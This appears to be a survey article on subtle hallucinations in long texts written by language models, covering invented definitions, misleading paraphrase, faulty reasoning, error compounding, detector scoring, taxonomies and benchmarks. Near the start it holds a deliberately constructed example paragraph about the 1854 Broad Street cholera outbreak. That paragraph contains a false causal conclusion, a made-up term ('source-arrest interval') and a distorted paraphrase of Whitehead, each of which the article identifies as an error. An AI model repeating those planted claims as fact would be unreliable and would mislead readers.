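# Subtle hallucinations in long texts written by language models: invented definitions, misleading paraphrase and wrong reasoning that reads well

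## What a subtle hallucination is, and why length matters

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeated prediction. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, y_L to a prompt x is therefore a product of small steps:

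P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how later rounds of training adapt the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Many products add a web search, but the model still generates the answer through the same loop.

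Nothing in the way a language model generates text ties good prose to true statements. A sentence with the wrong birth date is as grammatical as one with the right date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, each in the requested format. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Readers have trouble noticing such errors because they are used to well-formed sentences coming from people who mean something by them. For this reason, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) call correct syntax a "credibility hack" in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*.

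A hallucination is model output that reads as credible but is false or isn't supported by the source it claims to report. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for output that conflicts with the prompt or the training data. Under that definition, a model that repeats outdated text is wrong but not hallucinating. The broader definition suits long texts better because their readers seldom know what the training data contained.

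A language model can hallucinate without any intent to deceive. Kalai and colleagues derive such errors from the statistics of training, and their argument holds even when the training text contains no mistakes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls one class of these errors confabulation, a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give with full confidence when a memory is missing.

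### Two standards, and the unit of checking

Factuality is agreement with real-world facts, while faithfulness is agreement with the text that the model received or cites. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this distinction but notes that some researchers use "factuality" for both.

An answer can be true of the world and still contradict the text the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. A researcher who works on summaries might count this as a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not. Another of the paper's examples is closer to the problem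 with long texts. A news article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The summary gives the correct revenue but says the company exceeded expectations.

Some checking methods split a text into units smaller than a sentence. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a method for scoring the accuracy of long answers, uses atomic facts, which it defines as short sentences that each convey one piece of information, such as "Snow was a physician". It uses these small units because a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of sentences did in biographies written by ChatGPT.

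A subtle hallucination is an error in a meaning, a relation or an inference, so it cannot be pinned to a single wrong name, number or date. An evaluation can detect only errors in the units it checks. In the formal definition of Liu and colleagues, an output contains a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by the chosen standard, and whoever designs the evaluation decides how to turn the text into claims. If nobody turns a "therefore" into a claim, the inference is never checked. Subtle hallucinations occur largely in what the claims leave out.

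### One paragraph, three errors

The following paragraph is made up for this purpose. It imitates model output about the cholera outbreak of 1854 around Broad Street in London.

> On 7 September 1854 the physician John Snow urged the Board of Guardians of St James's parish to disable the Broad Street pump, and its handle was removed the next day. Fatal attacks of cholera fell from 143 on 1 September to 12 on 8 September, and to single figures afterwards. Removing the handle had therefore ended the outbreak. Epidemiologists call the time from closing a source to the end of an outbreak the source-arrest interval. In 1867 the curate Henry Whitehead agreed that the removal had probably had everything to do with stopping the cholera.

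The paragraph's names, dates and counts are all correct and all appear in UCLA's *Handle Removal, Index Case and Rev. Whitehead*, a page on the outbreak's history, but the paragraph is still misleading in three places.

The "therefore" is an example of wrong reasoning, a chain of sentences whose conclusion does not follow, even if each sentence is true or plausible. Fatal attacks had already dropped from 143 to 12 by the day the handle was removed, so the removal cannot explain that drop. The dates that refute the conclusion are in the same paragraph, one sentence earlier.

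An invented definition is a made-up meaning for a term that does not exist, or a wrong meaning for one that does. The "source-arrest interval" is not a term in epidemiology, but it sounds like one, and a reader who sees it among correct dates has little reason to look it up.

The sentence about Whitehead is a misleading paraphrase, which means it restates a real source but changes its scope, strength, direction or emphasis. Whitehead did write in 1867 that the removal had "probably everything to do with preventing a new outbreak", but he meant a second outbreak. The infant whose illness probably started the first one had lived beside the pump, and her father fell ill with cholera on the day the handle came off. His discharges would have drained toward the well. Whitehead called it a mistake to think that closing the pump had arrested the outbreak already under way. The paraphrase keeps his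 name, the year, the "probably" and most of his wording, but presents him as supporting the view he was correcting.

If the paragraph had put Snow's meeting on 17 September, a reader could have found the mistake by checking one reliable account. Norman and colleagues describe misstated facts like this as the easiest type of problem to identify, and add that they have attracted considerable development work for that reason. To find the errors in the example, a reader instead has to compare dates across sentences, establish that a term does not exist, and read Whitehead in context.

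Checking the false conclusion against outside sources may even make things worse, because a reader could find published support for it within minutes. *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae*, a review article, says that cases started to decline after the pump handle was removed. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* credits the removal with halting the epidemic, then says in the next sentence that the epidemic was already declining beforehand.

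### What length does

Suppose a text makes n claims, each claim is right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole text has no errors is pⁿ. For 100 claims that each have a 99% chance of being right, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Claims in the text | Each right 95% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
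| 500 | below 0.1% | 0.7% | 61% |

A hundred claims can fit on roughly one page. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined averaged 34.7 atomic facts in about 155 words, and at that density 100 facts fill about 450 words. For a page like that to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, a model could make only about one error in 2,000 claims.

The independence assumption is false, however. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats the formula as an aid to intuition, because a constraint misread early in an answer tends to make everything that depends on it wrong. Suppose the same 100 claims, with the same 1% error rate, are right or wrong together in 20 groups of five. The expected number of errors is still one, but the chance of a text with no errors rises to 0.99²⁰, about 82%, and every text that does go wrong contains at least five errors.

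A related argument applies the formula to tokens instead of claims, and concludes that long outputs from such models must collapse. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, both in 2023. The predicted collapse has not happened. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that multi-page outputs stay coherent and that models often correct themselves midway. It argues that most of the risk of error lies in a few key tokens, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. This answers the token argument well, but it is a weaker objection to applying the formula to claims, because an atomic fact usually has a risky token of its own, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

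One error can also lead to more. Each new token depends on everything before it, including mistakes, so after an error the model continues from what *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a corrupted prefix. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration using yes-or-no questions, which GPT-4 tended to answer before doing any working. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, it answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9,677 as the reason (the product is actually 9,685). In a separate session, it denied that 13 is a factor. Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when they were presented separately. It could recognise most of these errors, but made them because it had already given a wrong answer. Prompting it to reason first reduced the error rate on the prime number questions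 to 10% or less.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They then planted a false fact, such as a wrong birth date, in the opening sentence and let the model continue. The next sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate, and the rest was no less accurate than without the planted error. The correlation between errors in adjacent facts was about 0.1, and it disappeared for facts further apart. Their main explanation for the decline with length is that the model runs out of facts it has learned reliably. Biographies that spread the same number of words over two topics were two to three percentage points more accurate than those that stayed on one.

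Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, interprets the evidence differently. In open models of the Qwen3 family, a claim that followed an unsupported claim was more likely to be unsupported than one that followed a supported claim, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors overall. The ratio rose because the chance of an unsupported claim fell from 74% to 29% after a supported claim as the models grew, but fell more slowly after an unsupported one.

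Much of the apparent gap between a correlation of 0.1 and a factor of 1.71 comes from the choice of measure. At an error rate near 9%, a correlation of 0.1 implies roughly an 18% chance of error after an error, more than double the 8% chance after a correct fact. The studies disagree mainly about how long the effect lasts. Chakrabarti adjusted the models' token probabilities at risky points, using a stronger model as the reference, and cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. That suggests the effect lasts, but because the stronger model guided the output, it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from preventing the spread of errors. Zhao and colleagues planted errors on which little depends. A biography, for example, can continue correctly after a wrong birth date. Neither study tested a wrong definition, which the rest of the text would probably keep using.

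### How to score a detector

Researchers report detection results using a few measures, which one small example can explain. Suppose a text has 100 sentences, 20 with errors and 80 without. A detector flags 24 sentences, 16 with errors and 8 without.

| Measure | Meaning | In this count |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged sentences that are faulty | 16 of 24, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of faulty sentences that the detector flags | 16 of 20, or 80% |
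| False positive rate | Share of sound sentences that the detector flags | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 73% |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number and is low if either is low. Plain accuracy, the share of all sentences judged correctly, is less useful here because a detector that never flags anything would score 80%.

Unlike all of these measures, AUC does not depend on the threshold that separates suspicious sentences from acceptable ones. Many detectors give each sentence a score, and AUC is the chance that a random faulty sentence gets a more suspicious score than a random sound one. In the example above, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the faulty sentence scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

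Precision also depends on how common errors are, so it is lower for good models, which make fewer of them. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, but only one sentence in 100 is faulty, the detector will raise about 12 false alarms for every error it finds. Its precision drops to about 7%, so low that a reader would soon stop looking at the flags.

Published detection figures apply only to the kinds of error a detector targets. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a model with web search to label fabricated details in long answers. To test the labels, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling model found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Probes trained on such labels (small classifiers that read a model's internal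 activations) reached an AUC of 0.90 on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. These are strong results for detecting fabricated entities such as names, dates and citations. The entities in the Broad Street paragraph are all correct, so the probes are not designed to catch what is wrong with it.

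## How existing taxonomies classify these errors

A detector can learn only the kinds of error that someone has labelled for it, and the labels come from a taxonomy. Researchers have published many taxonomies. Some sort errors by what the text conflicts with, others by linguistic form or likely cause. Some give the false "therefore" in the Broad Street paragraph its own category, some group it with wrong names, and others have no category for it.

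### What the text conflicts with

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) drew an early and influential distinction between two kinds of hallucination in news summaries. It counted any part of a summary as hallucinated if the source document did not support it, but exempted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. In one example, the article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that Sadiq Khan was his likely rival. A summary that called Khan a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination because it combined details from the article into a false claim. Summaries that called Goldsmith "Nigel" or gave the election year as 2016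 contained extrinsic ones because those details were not in the article, even though the year was correct.

Three annotators marked summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries from each of four systems contained words that all three marked as hallucinated. So did 77% of the summaries that journalists had written, because a BBC article's opening sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article lacks. To measure how far the annotators agreed, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa:

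κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, which is fairly high, when annotators sorted words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic. However, the researchers had chosen one-sentence summaries, partly because they are easier to annotate.

Later writers changed the definitions. Huang and colleagues describe an intrinsic hallucination as output that conflicts with the source, and an extrinsic one as output that nobody can verify from the source. This change moves many misleading paraphrases from intrinsic to extrinsic. Suppose researchers write that a drug may reduce pain, and a summary drops the "may". All the material comes from the source, so the error is intrinsic under the 2020 definition. But the original sentence neither supports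 nor contradicts the stronger claim, so the error is extrinsic under the later definition.

For general-purpose models, Huang and colleagues replaced this pair with factuality and faithfulness. Their factuality errors include wrong entities, such as saying that Edison developed the telephone, and wrong relations, such as saying that he invented the light bulb, which he improved. Another type is fabrication, which covers unverifiable claims and overclaims. An example of an unverifiable claim is that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. It would be an overclaim to say that the tower is widely recognised as the start of the global green architecture movement, which has many roots.

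Faithfulness errors are departures from the user's instructions, from the supplied context or from the rest of the output. A departure from the rest of the output is called a logical inconsistency. For example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 might correctly reach 2x = 8 and then conclude that x = 3.

This category suits a text that contradicts itself, but an argument can be fallacious without contradiction, as in "Cases fell after the handle came off, so the removal caused the fall." The argument's false conclusion would count as a relation error, like the Edison light bulb example, and that label would not show that the inference is at fault.

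Bang and colleagues object to this arrangement because it mixes hallucination with factuality. They separate the two mainly because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline to answer when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while supplying documents can improve factuality. They return to the terms intrinsic and extrinsic, but define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. Since training sets differ between models, they draw test questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on.

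Their definition excludes some subtle errors. If a model had learned from published articles that removing the pump handle halted the Broad Street epidemic, repeating the claim would mislead readers, but it would count as a factual error and not a hallucination.

### Where in the language the error sits

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted errors by linguistic form. Their examples come from a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019. Three categories cover errors inside a single statement:

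- In a relation error, the verb or other predicate is wrong: the FDA "rejected" the vaccine.
- In an entity error, a main participant is wrong: the FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine.
- In a circumstance error, a detail such as time, place, manner or modality is wrong: the approval came in 2014.

Discourse errors are errors in how statements connect. One type, the coreference error, is a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing. The other, the discourse link error, is a wrong connection between statements, such as a false cause or a wrong order of events. According to the Ebola text, scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and then show successful trials. The faulty summary includes the sequencing and the trials but puts the trials first. Two further categories cover information from outside the article and sentences too ungrammatical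 to check.

The false "therefore" is a discourse link error. Annotators could find such errors because they judged each sentence with the whole summary in view. They labelled 4,942 sentences in 2,250 summaries from two collections. Discourse errors were common in the collection whose summaries averaged three sentences. There were none in the other, because each summary was a single sentence and had no links between sentences to get wrong. A benchmark of short answers would miss these errors for the same reason.

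The stronger models of the time, BERTSum and BART, had about half the error rate of an older system on the longer summaries. The improvement came from fewer errors inside single statements, and discourse errors made up a larger share of what remained. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested three automatic checkers on these annotations and found that all generally did worst on discourse errors. Both results concern models far weaker than current ones, so they show where progress was slow then, not how often today's models make such errors.

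Three annotators labelled each sentence and agreed moderately on whether it was factual (κ = 0.58). They agreed less on the category of error when all three considered a sentence faulty (κ = 0.39). Majority votes were more reliable and agreed closely with an expert's labels on 201 sentences (κ = 0.86).

### Why the model made the error

A third approach starts from the training data. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models to prompts in nine areas, including biographies, summaries, code and scientific references. Automatic checkers split each answer into small units and compared them with a trusted source. For GPT-4, the share of unsupported units ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task. The researchers then searched large training corpora for a selection of the false claims and defined three types:

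- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the training data contained an incorrect fact, or the model took a fact out of context.
- **Type C:** the training data contained neither a correct nor an incorrect version, and the model overgeneralised.

Wrong claims about where US senators had studied were often Type A errors. References to software packages that do not exist were often Type B errors, because the same invented names already appeared in the training corpora. Bang and colleagues do not count Type B errors of this sort as hallucinations.

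The types can overlap. If a model was trained on both correct and mistaken accounts of the pump handle's removal, an error about it would be both Type A and Type B. The scheme also works only for errors about facts that somebody can look up. The "source-arrest interval" would be Type C if no text had used the phrase, but an invalid step between two true statements can't be classified by searching a corpus.

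The measurement also largely misses misleading paraphrase. In the task on scientific references, the checker looks up whether each cited title exists. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a model may attach a false claim to a real reference, but leave that error to future work.

### Eleven categories and how well a detector finds them

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) extended the scheme of Huang and colleagues and used it to train detection models. The hierarchy has three levels, with faithfulness and factuality at the top, five groups below them and eleven categories at the bottom. The F1 scores are for their 14-billion-parameter model, which gets credit only if it also names the right category.

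| Group | Category | What is wrong with the output | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: instruction | Task type inconsistency | It performs a different task from the one requested | 63% |
| | Task requirement inconsistency | It breaks a requirement such as length, format or tone | 47% |
| Faithfulness: input context | Contradiction with input content | It conflicts with the supplied text | 71% |
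| | Baseless information | It adds unsupported details where the task forbids them | 85% |
| | Information omission | It leaves out details that the task requires | 71% |
| Faithfulness: internal | Contradiction within output content | It contradicts itself or reasons badly | 74% |
| | Structural incoherence | It is repetitive, disjointed or incomplete | 90% |
| Factuality: contradiction | Factual recall error | One atomic fact is wrong | 36% |
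| | Factual inference error | Several facts are incomplete, confused or wrongly connected | 27% |
| Factuality: fabrication | Fabricated entity | It introduces a thing, name or concept that does not exist | 81% |
| | Fictional attribution | It makes up claims or quotations about something real | 70% |

Recall errors and inference errors differ in how many facts they involve. The claim that Lionel Messi now plays for Barcelona is a recall error, because one atomic fact is wrong. An inference error involves several facts. It may confuse two periods, drop an essential condition or reverse cause and effect, so that the answer seems to be based on facts but misleads. The conclusion about the Broad Street pump fits this description closely.

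The detector was worst at inference errors, correctly identifying 9 of the 54 in the test set, compared with 21 of the 66 recall errors. It often labelled both kinds as free of hallucination, and sometimes mistook inference errors for recall errors. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage to the input raised the F1 score for inference errors from 27% to 52%, but for recall errors only from 36% to 38%. Xu and colleagues conclude that connecting several facts depends especially on outside knowledge. The figures are rough because there were so few test items, but they suggest that some apparent failures of reasoning come from missing knowledge.

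The hierarchy also includes "flawed reasoning" in its definition of contradiction within output content, but the criteria for building and checking examples require two parts of the output to contradict each other. In the published example, a recipe for a White Grapefruit Mule ends by wishing the reader a good Red Grapefruit Mule. The score of 74% is therefore mainly evidence about contradictions, and the model could do much worse on fallacies that don't involve a contradiction.

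Invented definitions similarly fall into two categories. A made-up term is a fabricated entity, such as the "Sapphire Lattice", supposedly an underwater crystal network that makes tropical seas turquoise. Detection scores for this category were high, and rose to 98% with Wikipedia passages. A wrong meaning for a real term is a recall error if it involves a single fact, and the best score for recall errors was 38%. A detector that reliably identifies made-up terms can therefore still be poor at detecting wrong definitions of real ones.

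Xu and colleagues made the faulty texts by having GPT-4o insert one error of a chosen type into a correct answer. For the test set, two of the researchers then judged whether each error fitted its category and met the other criteria, and they agreed on 80.56% of the items. This figure should not be compared with Pagnoni and colleagues' kappa of 0.39, because it is a raw percentage and because checking a proposed label is easier than choosing among eleven. About a third of the items failed the check, and the researchers edited those they could fix.

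The detector separated faulty from sound texts with 89% accuracy on this test set. On FaithBench, a set of summaries by modern language models, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faulty and sound texts) was only 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained only to decide whether a text contained an error reached 58%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors do not capture the variety of natural ones. They also acknowledge that their method handles only one faulty span at a time, and an argument that goes wrong gradually over a page may not have a distinct faulty span.

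### Schemes with a class for reasoning

Some surveys classify logical errors separately from faithfulness errors. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists logical inconsistencies alongside factual and faithfulness hallucinations, and includes reasoning errors as well as contradictions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also lists logical inconsistencies separately, and cites earlier work in which they account for 19% of cases.

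*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) reports a much lower share. In answers from an Arabic language model, logical inconsistency was one of five main types but made up only 1.1% of the marked spans, compared with 58.9% for factual contradiction. Neither percentage is a general rate, because the models, tasks and definitions differ. Marking spans may also lower the count, because annotators have to select faulty words and a bad inference may contain none.

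The scheme that best fits all three kinds of subtle error comes from a narrower field. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, studied errors in peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They adapted nine broad types from an earlier scheme called HalluMeasure:

| Type | The claim in the review |
|---|---|
| Number | gives a different number from the paper |
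| Entity | swaps, misstates or inserts a name or other noun phrase |
| False concatenation | wrongly combines information about several things or events |
| Attribution failure | credits the wrong source, or none |
| Overgeneralization | starts from accurate information but is too broad |
| Reasoning error | starts from accurate information but draws an unsupported conclusion |
| Hyperbole | starts from accurate information but exaggerates it |
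| Temporal | gets the tense, time reference or modality wrong, such as "will" for "might" |
| Context-based meaning error | misreads an idiom or a word with several meanings |

Overgeneralization, hyperbole and changing "might" to "will" are common forms of misleading paraphrase that most other schemes do not name. Lin and colleagues used several language models to divide the nine types into finer ones, and experts then reviewed the overlaps. The final tree has 265 nodes, with one branch running from "number" through "year discrepancy" to "citation year substitution". The finest types served as instructions for inserting errors into real reviews.

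General-purpose models were poor at naming the error types. Given a faulty sentence and evidence from the paper, GPT-5.2 reached an average F1 of 0.28 over the nine types, and the best model without special training reached 0.33. The models did better on numbers and entities than on hyperbole, temporal errors and context-based meaning. After training on such examples, a model with only 7 billion parameters reached 0.86, so models can learn these distinctions, at least for errors generated by following set instructions.

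Results on 1,161 authentic reviews were less encouraging. Annotators found 20 hallucinations, and a trained detector caught all of them, but its false positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review and each hallucination was in a different review, the detector wrongly flagged about 250 reviews, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

### Where the three kinds fall

Classifying invented definitions, misleading paraphrase and wrong reasoning under existing taxonomies takes some judgement, because none of the taxonomies was designed around these errors. The classifications below follow the taxonomies' published definitions.

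| Scheme | Invented definition | Misleading paraphrase | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic; intrinsic if it distorts a meaning given in the source | Intrinsic | No cell of its own; intrinsic if it misconnects facts from the source |
| Huang and colleagues | Fabrication for a made-up term; factual contradiction for a real one | Context inconsistency if the source was supplied; otherwise a relation error or overclaim | Logical inconsistency if the text contradicts itself; otherwise a relation error |
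| Bang and colleagues | Extrinsic, unless the training data contain the same definition | Intrinsic if the source was supplied; otherwise extrinsic | No cell of its own; counts only if it conflicts with the prompt or training data |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Information from outside the article | Relation, entity or circumstance error | Discourse link error |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Type C for a made-up term; A or B for a real one | Type A or B | No cell |
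| Xu and colleagues | Fabricated entity for a made-up term; recall error for a real one | Contradiction with input, baseless information or omission; possibly fictional attribution if the source was not supplied | Factual inference error or contradiction within output |
| Li and colleagues | Factual | No clear cell, because faithfulness here means following instructions | Logical inconsistency |
| Lin and colleagues | Entity, or context-based meaning error | Overgeneralization, hyperbole, temporal or attribution failure | Reasoning error or false concatenation |

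Taxonomies spread misleading paraphrase across more categories than either of the other two errors. In several schemes, its category depends on whether the source was in the prompt, even though the reader sees the same sentence either way. A benchmark that reports one total for "faithfulness" could therefore include many of these errors or almost none. Taxonomies mainly divide invented definitions into those for made-up terms and those that give real terms the wrong meaning.

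### Whether a reasoning error is a hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether wrong reasoning counts as hallucination. Li and colleagues go furthest in including it, defining a "procedural hallucination" as an answer in which every statement is true but the model reached them through flawed reasoning or without support in its training data. They argue that such an answer is right only by coincidence, so nobody can rely on the model to be right next time.

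Their formal condition does not quite capture this idea. With D as the set of true statements and X as the part of it in the training data, an answer is a procedural hallucination if

every statement s in the answer belongs to D, and no single item x in X supports any s.

The condition concerns where an answer's statements come from, not the reasoning that connects them. If a model validly combines facts from two documents to reach a conclusion that neither supports alone, an answer consisting of that conclusion would meet the condition. A fallacious argument built from well-documented statements would not, because the training data support each statement.

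A simpler reason to include this error is that it meets the ordinary definition of a hallucination, regardless of what happened inside the model. "Removing the handle had therefore ended the outbreak" is a false claim about cause, and readers who trust the text will believe it just as they would believe a wrong date.

The argument against using "hallucination" so broadly is that a word covering every mistake doesn't help explain any of them. Li and colleagues' general definition counts any response outside the set of acceptable answers as a hallucination, which makes the word nearly a synonym for "error". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* lists reasoning inconsistencies among the many failures that researchers call hallucinations, often without defining the term, and argues that this usage hides their causes and holds back remedies. It proposes "confident incorrect response" instead.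 That term would still cover a confident fallacy with a false conclusion, but not a bad argument that reaches a true conclusion.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a scheme for answers to scholarly questions, puts contradictions and errors of logic under "incorrect answer" and wrong terminology under "hallucinations". One system, asked about "BVI noise", expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" and then discussed the wrong physics. The explanation was consistent with itself, so a check for contradictions alone would have missed the error. The scheme would put the mistaken definition and the argument that followed from it under different headings, although they were one failure.

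The best reason to separate recall errors from inference errors is that a missing fact needs a source, while a bad inference needs better reasoning. However, in Xu and colleagues' test, a Wikipedia passage helped far more with inference errors than with recall errors. The two are also hard to tell apart from the output alone, because a false conclusion doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or misused the facts it had.

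When checking long texts, it makes sense to count a false or unsupported inference as a hallucination and to report it separately from wrong facts. The category an error is filed under matters less than whether the error is on the checker's list. When ten experts reviewed answers for *An Expert Schema* without a list of error types, at most three mentioned any given type of hallucination. With the list, five identified made-up citation details.

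## Invented definitions

A language model, like a human reader, can guess the meaning of an unfamiliar term from its parts. In "source-arrest interval", for example, "source" and "arrest" suggest stopping something where it begins, and an interval is a stretch of time. Asking what the term means also presupposes that it exists, and the most natural continuation is a definition. Training that rewards guessing strengthens the tendency to supply one, and nothing in the definition's wording shows that it is a guess.

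### From talent to fault

Inventing definitions looked like a talent in 2021, when Malkin, Lanka and colleagues tested GPT-3 on made-up words in *GPT Perdetry Test*. They trained a small network on the spelling of English words, used it to produce new ones, and gave these to GPT-3 in the format of a dictionary entry. GPT-3 defined "perdetry" as an instance of inventing words, especially as a hobby. After some filtering and light editing, the researchers showed people two words and two definitions and asked them to match each word to its definition. People chose GPT-3's own matching 71% of the time for pairs of invented nouns and 60% of the time for verbs.

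The researchers also compared people's choices with GPT-3's probabilities. If p(d | w) is the probability of definition d after word w, then for two words and their definitions they calculated

log [ p(d₂ | w₁) × p(d₁ | w₂) ÷ ( p(d₁ | w₁) × p(d₂ | w₂) ) ]

The value is negative when GPT-3 favours the original matching over the swapped one, and the more negative it was, the more confident people were in the original matching. Endings such as "-ist" made some matchings obvious, but the same tendency held for pairs without such clues. Readers and the model evidently match words to meanings in similar ways, which helps explain why readers rarely find a made-up definition odd.

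Twenty-five participants compared GPT-3's definitions of 20 invented words with those of the people who coined them, and preferred GPT-3's in 40% of cases. One of the words, "occhiolism", was coined to mean the awareness of how small one's perspective is, but GPT-3 defined it as a belief that personal power increases with height.

In *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) used the same ability to test for hallucination. They had GPT-3.5 make up 1,000 terms from common words, such as "turbo-jump dribble" for basketball, and discarded the 210 that a Google search found. The model had therefore often produced real terms when told to invent them. Each question combined an invented term with a similar real one. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B both gave valid answers less than 6% of the time. Most of their other answers contained hallucinations, and the rest left out a term.

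In April 2025, people typed made-up sayings into Google, followed by the word "meaning", and AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above the search results, explained them. The explanation for "You can't lick a badger twice" was that nobody can trick the same person a second time. This is a fairly good interpretation of the words, but AI Overviews wrongly presented it as the meaning of an established saying.

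### How PhantomBench makes things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a far larger test, with 62,411 items that don't exist. Of these, 36,901 are terms (abstract concepts from medicine, science and law) and 25,510 are entities (such as events, conferences and creative works).

Their program invents a term by taking a real one and replacing half its words. Some replacements come from other real terms, and others are blends of two words that keep familiar beginnings and endings. For example, it blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To invent entities, the program separates common patterns from the rarer words that make a name specific, then recombines them. It combines "Methods in" with "Intelligent Human" to name a conference, and "Battle for" with "Wagner" to name a historical event.

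The program then searches for each result in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents with more than 2.6 trillion tokens. It tries four capitalization patterns and discards the item if it finds even one exact match. This removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen then thinned out the overused entity patterns among the rest to reach the final number.

Two fluent English speakers rated samples of the invented terms and entities alongside rare real ones. They found the invented terms about as plausible as the real ones, but they agreed with each other so little that this is weak evidence. The invented entities sounded less specific than the real ones.

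Four kinds of question apply to every item: whether it exists, what it means, when it arose and where. For subsets of the terms, there are also questions about the origin of the name, practical uses and related concepts. All but the existence question take the item's reality for granted. Since any information about a nonexistent thing is false, scoring needs no reference answer. The hallucination rate for N responses r₁, …, r_N is

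HR = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[Abstain(rᵢ) = False]

where the bracket counts 1 for every response that does not abstain. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which responses abstain, and it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Its instructions are lenient. A response that openly guesses at a meaning from the parts of the term, with enough uncertainty, counts as an abstention. A model can therefore interpret an unfamiliar term and still score perfectly, provided it labels the interpretation as a guess.

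### Denying a term and then defining it

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they wrongly said yes to 16.2% of the items when asked whether the items existed, and explained 33.4% when asked what the items meant. Across the four basic questions, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated 73.3% of the time, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Other models answered questions about smaller samples. The figures below are hallucination rates on 1,060 invented terms.

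| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
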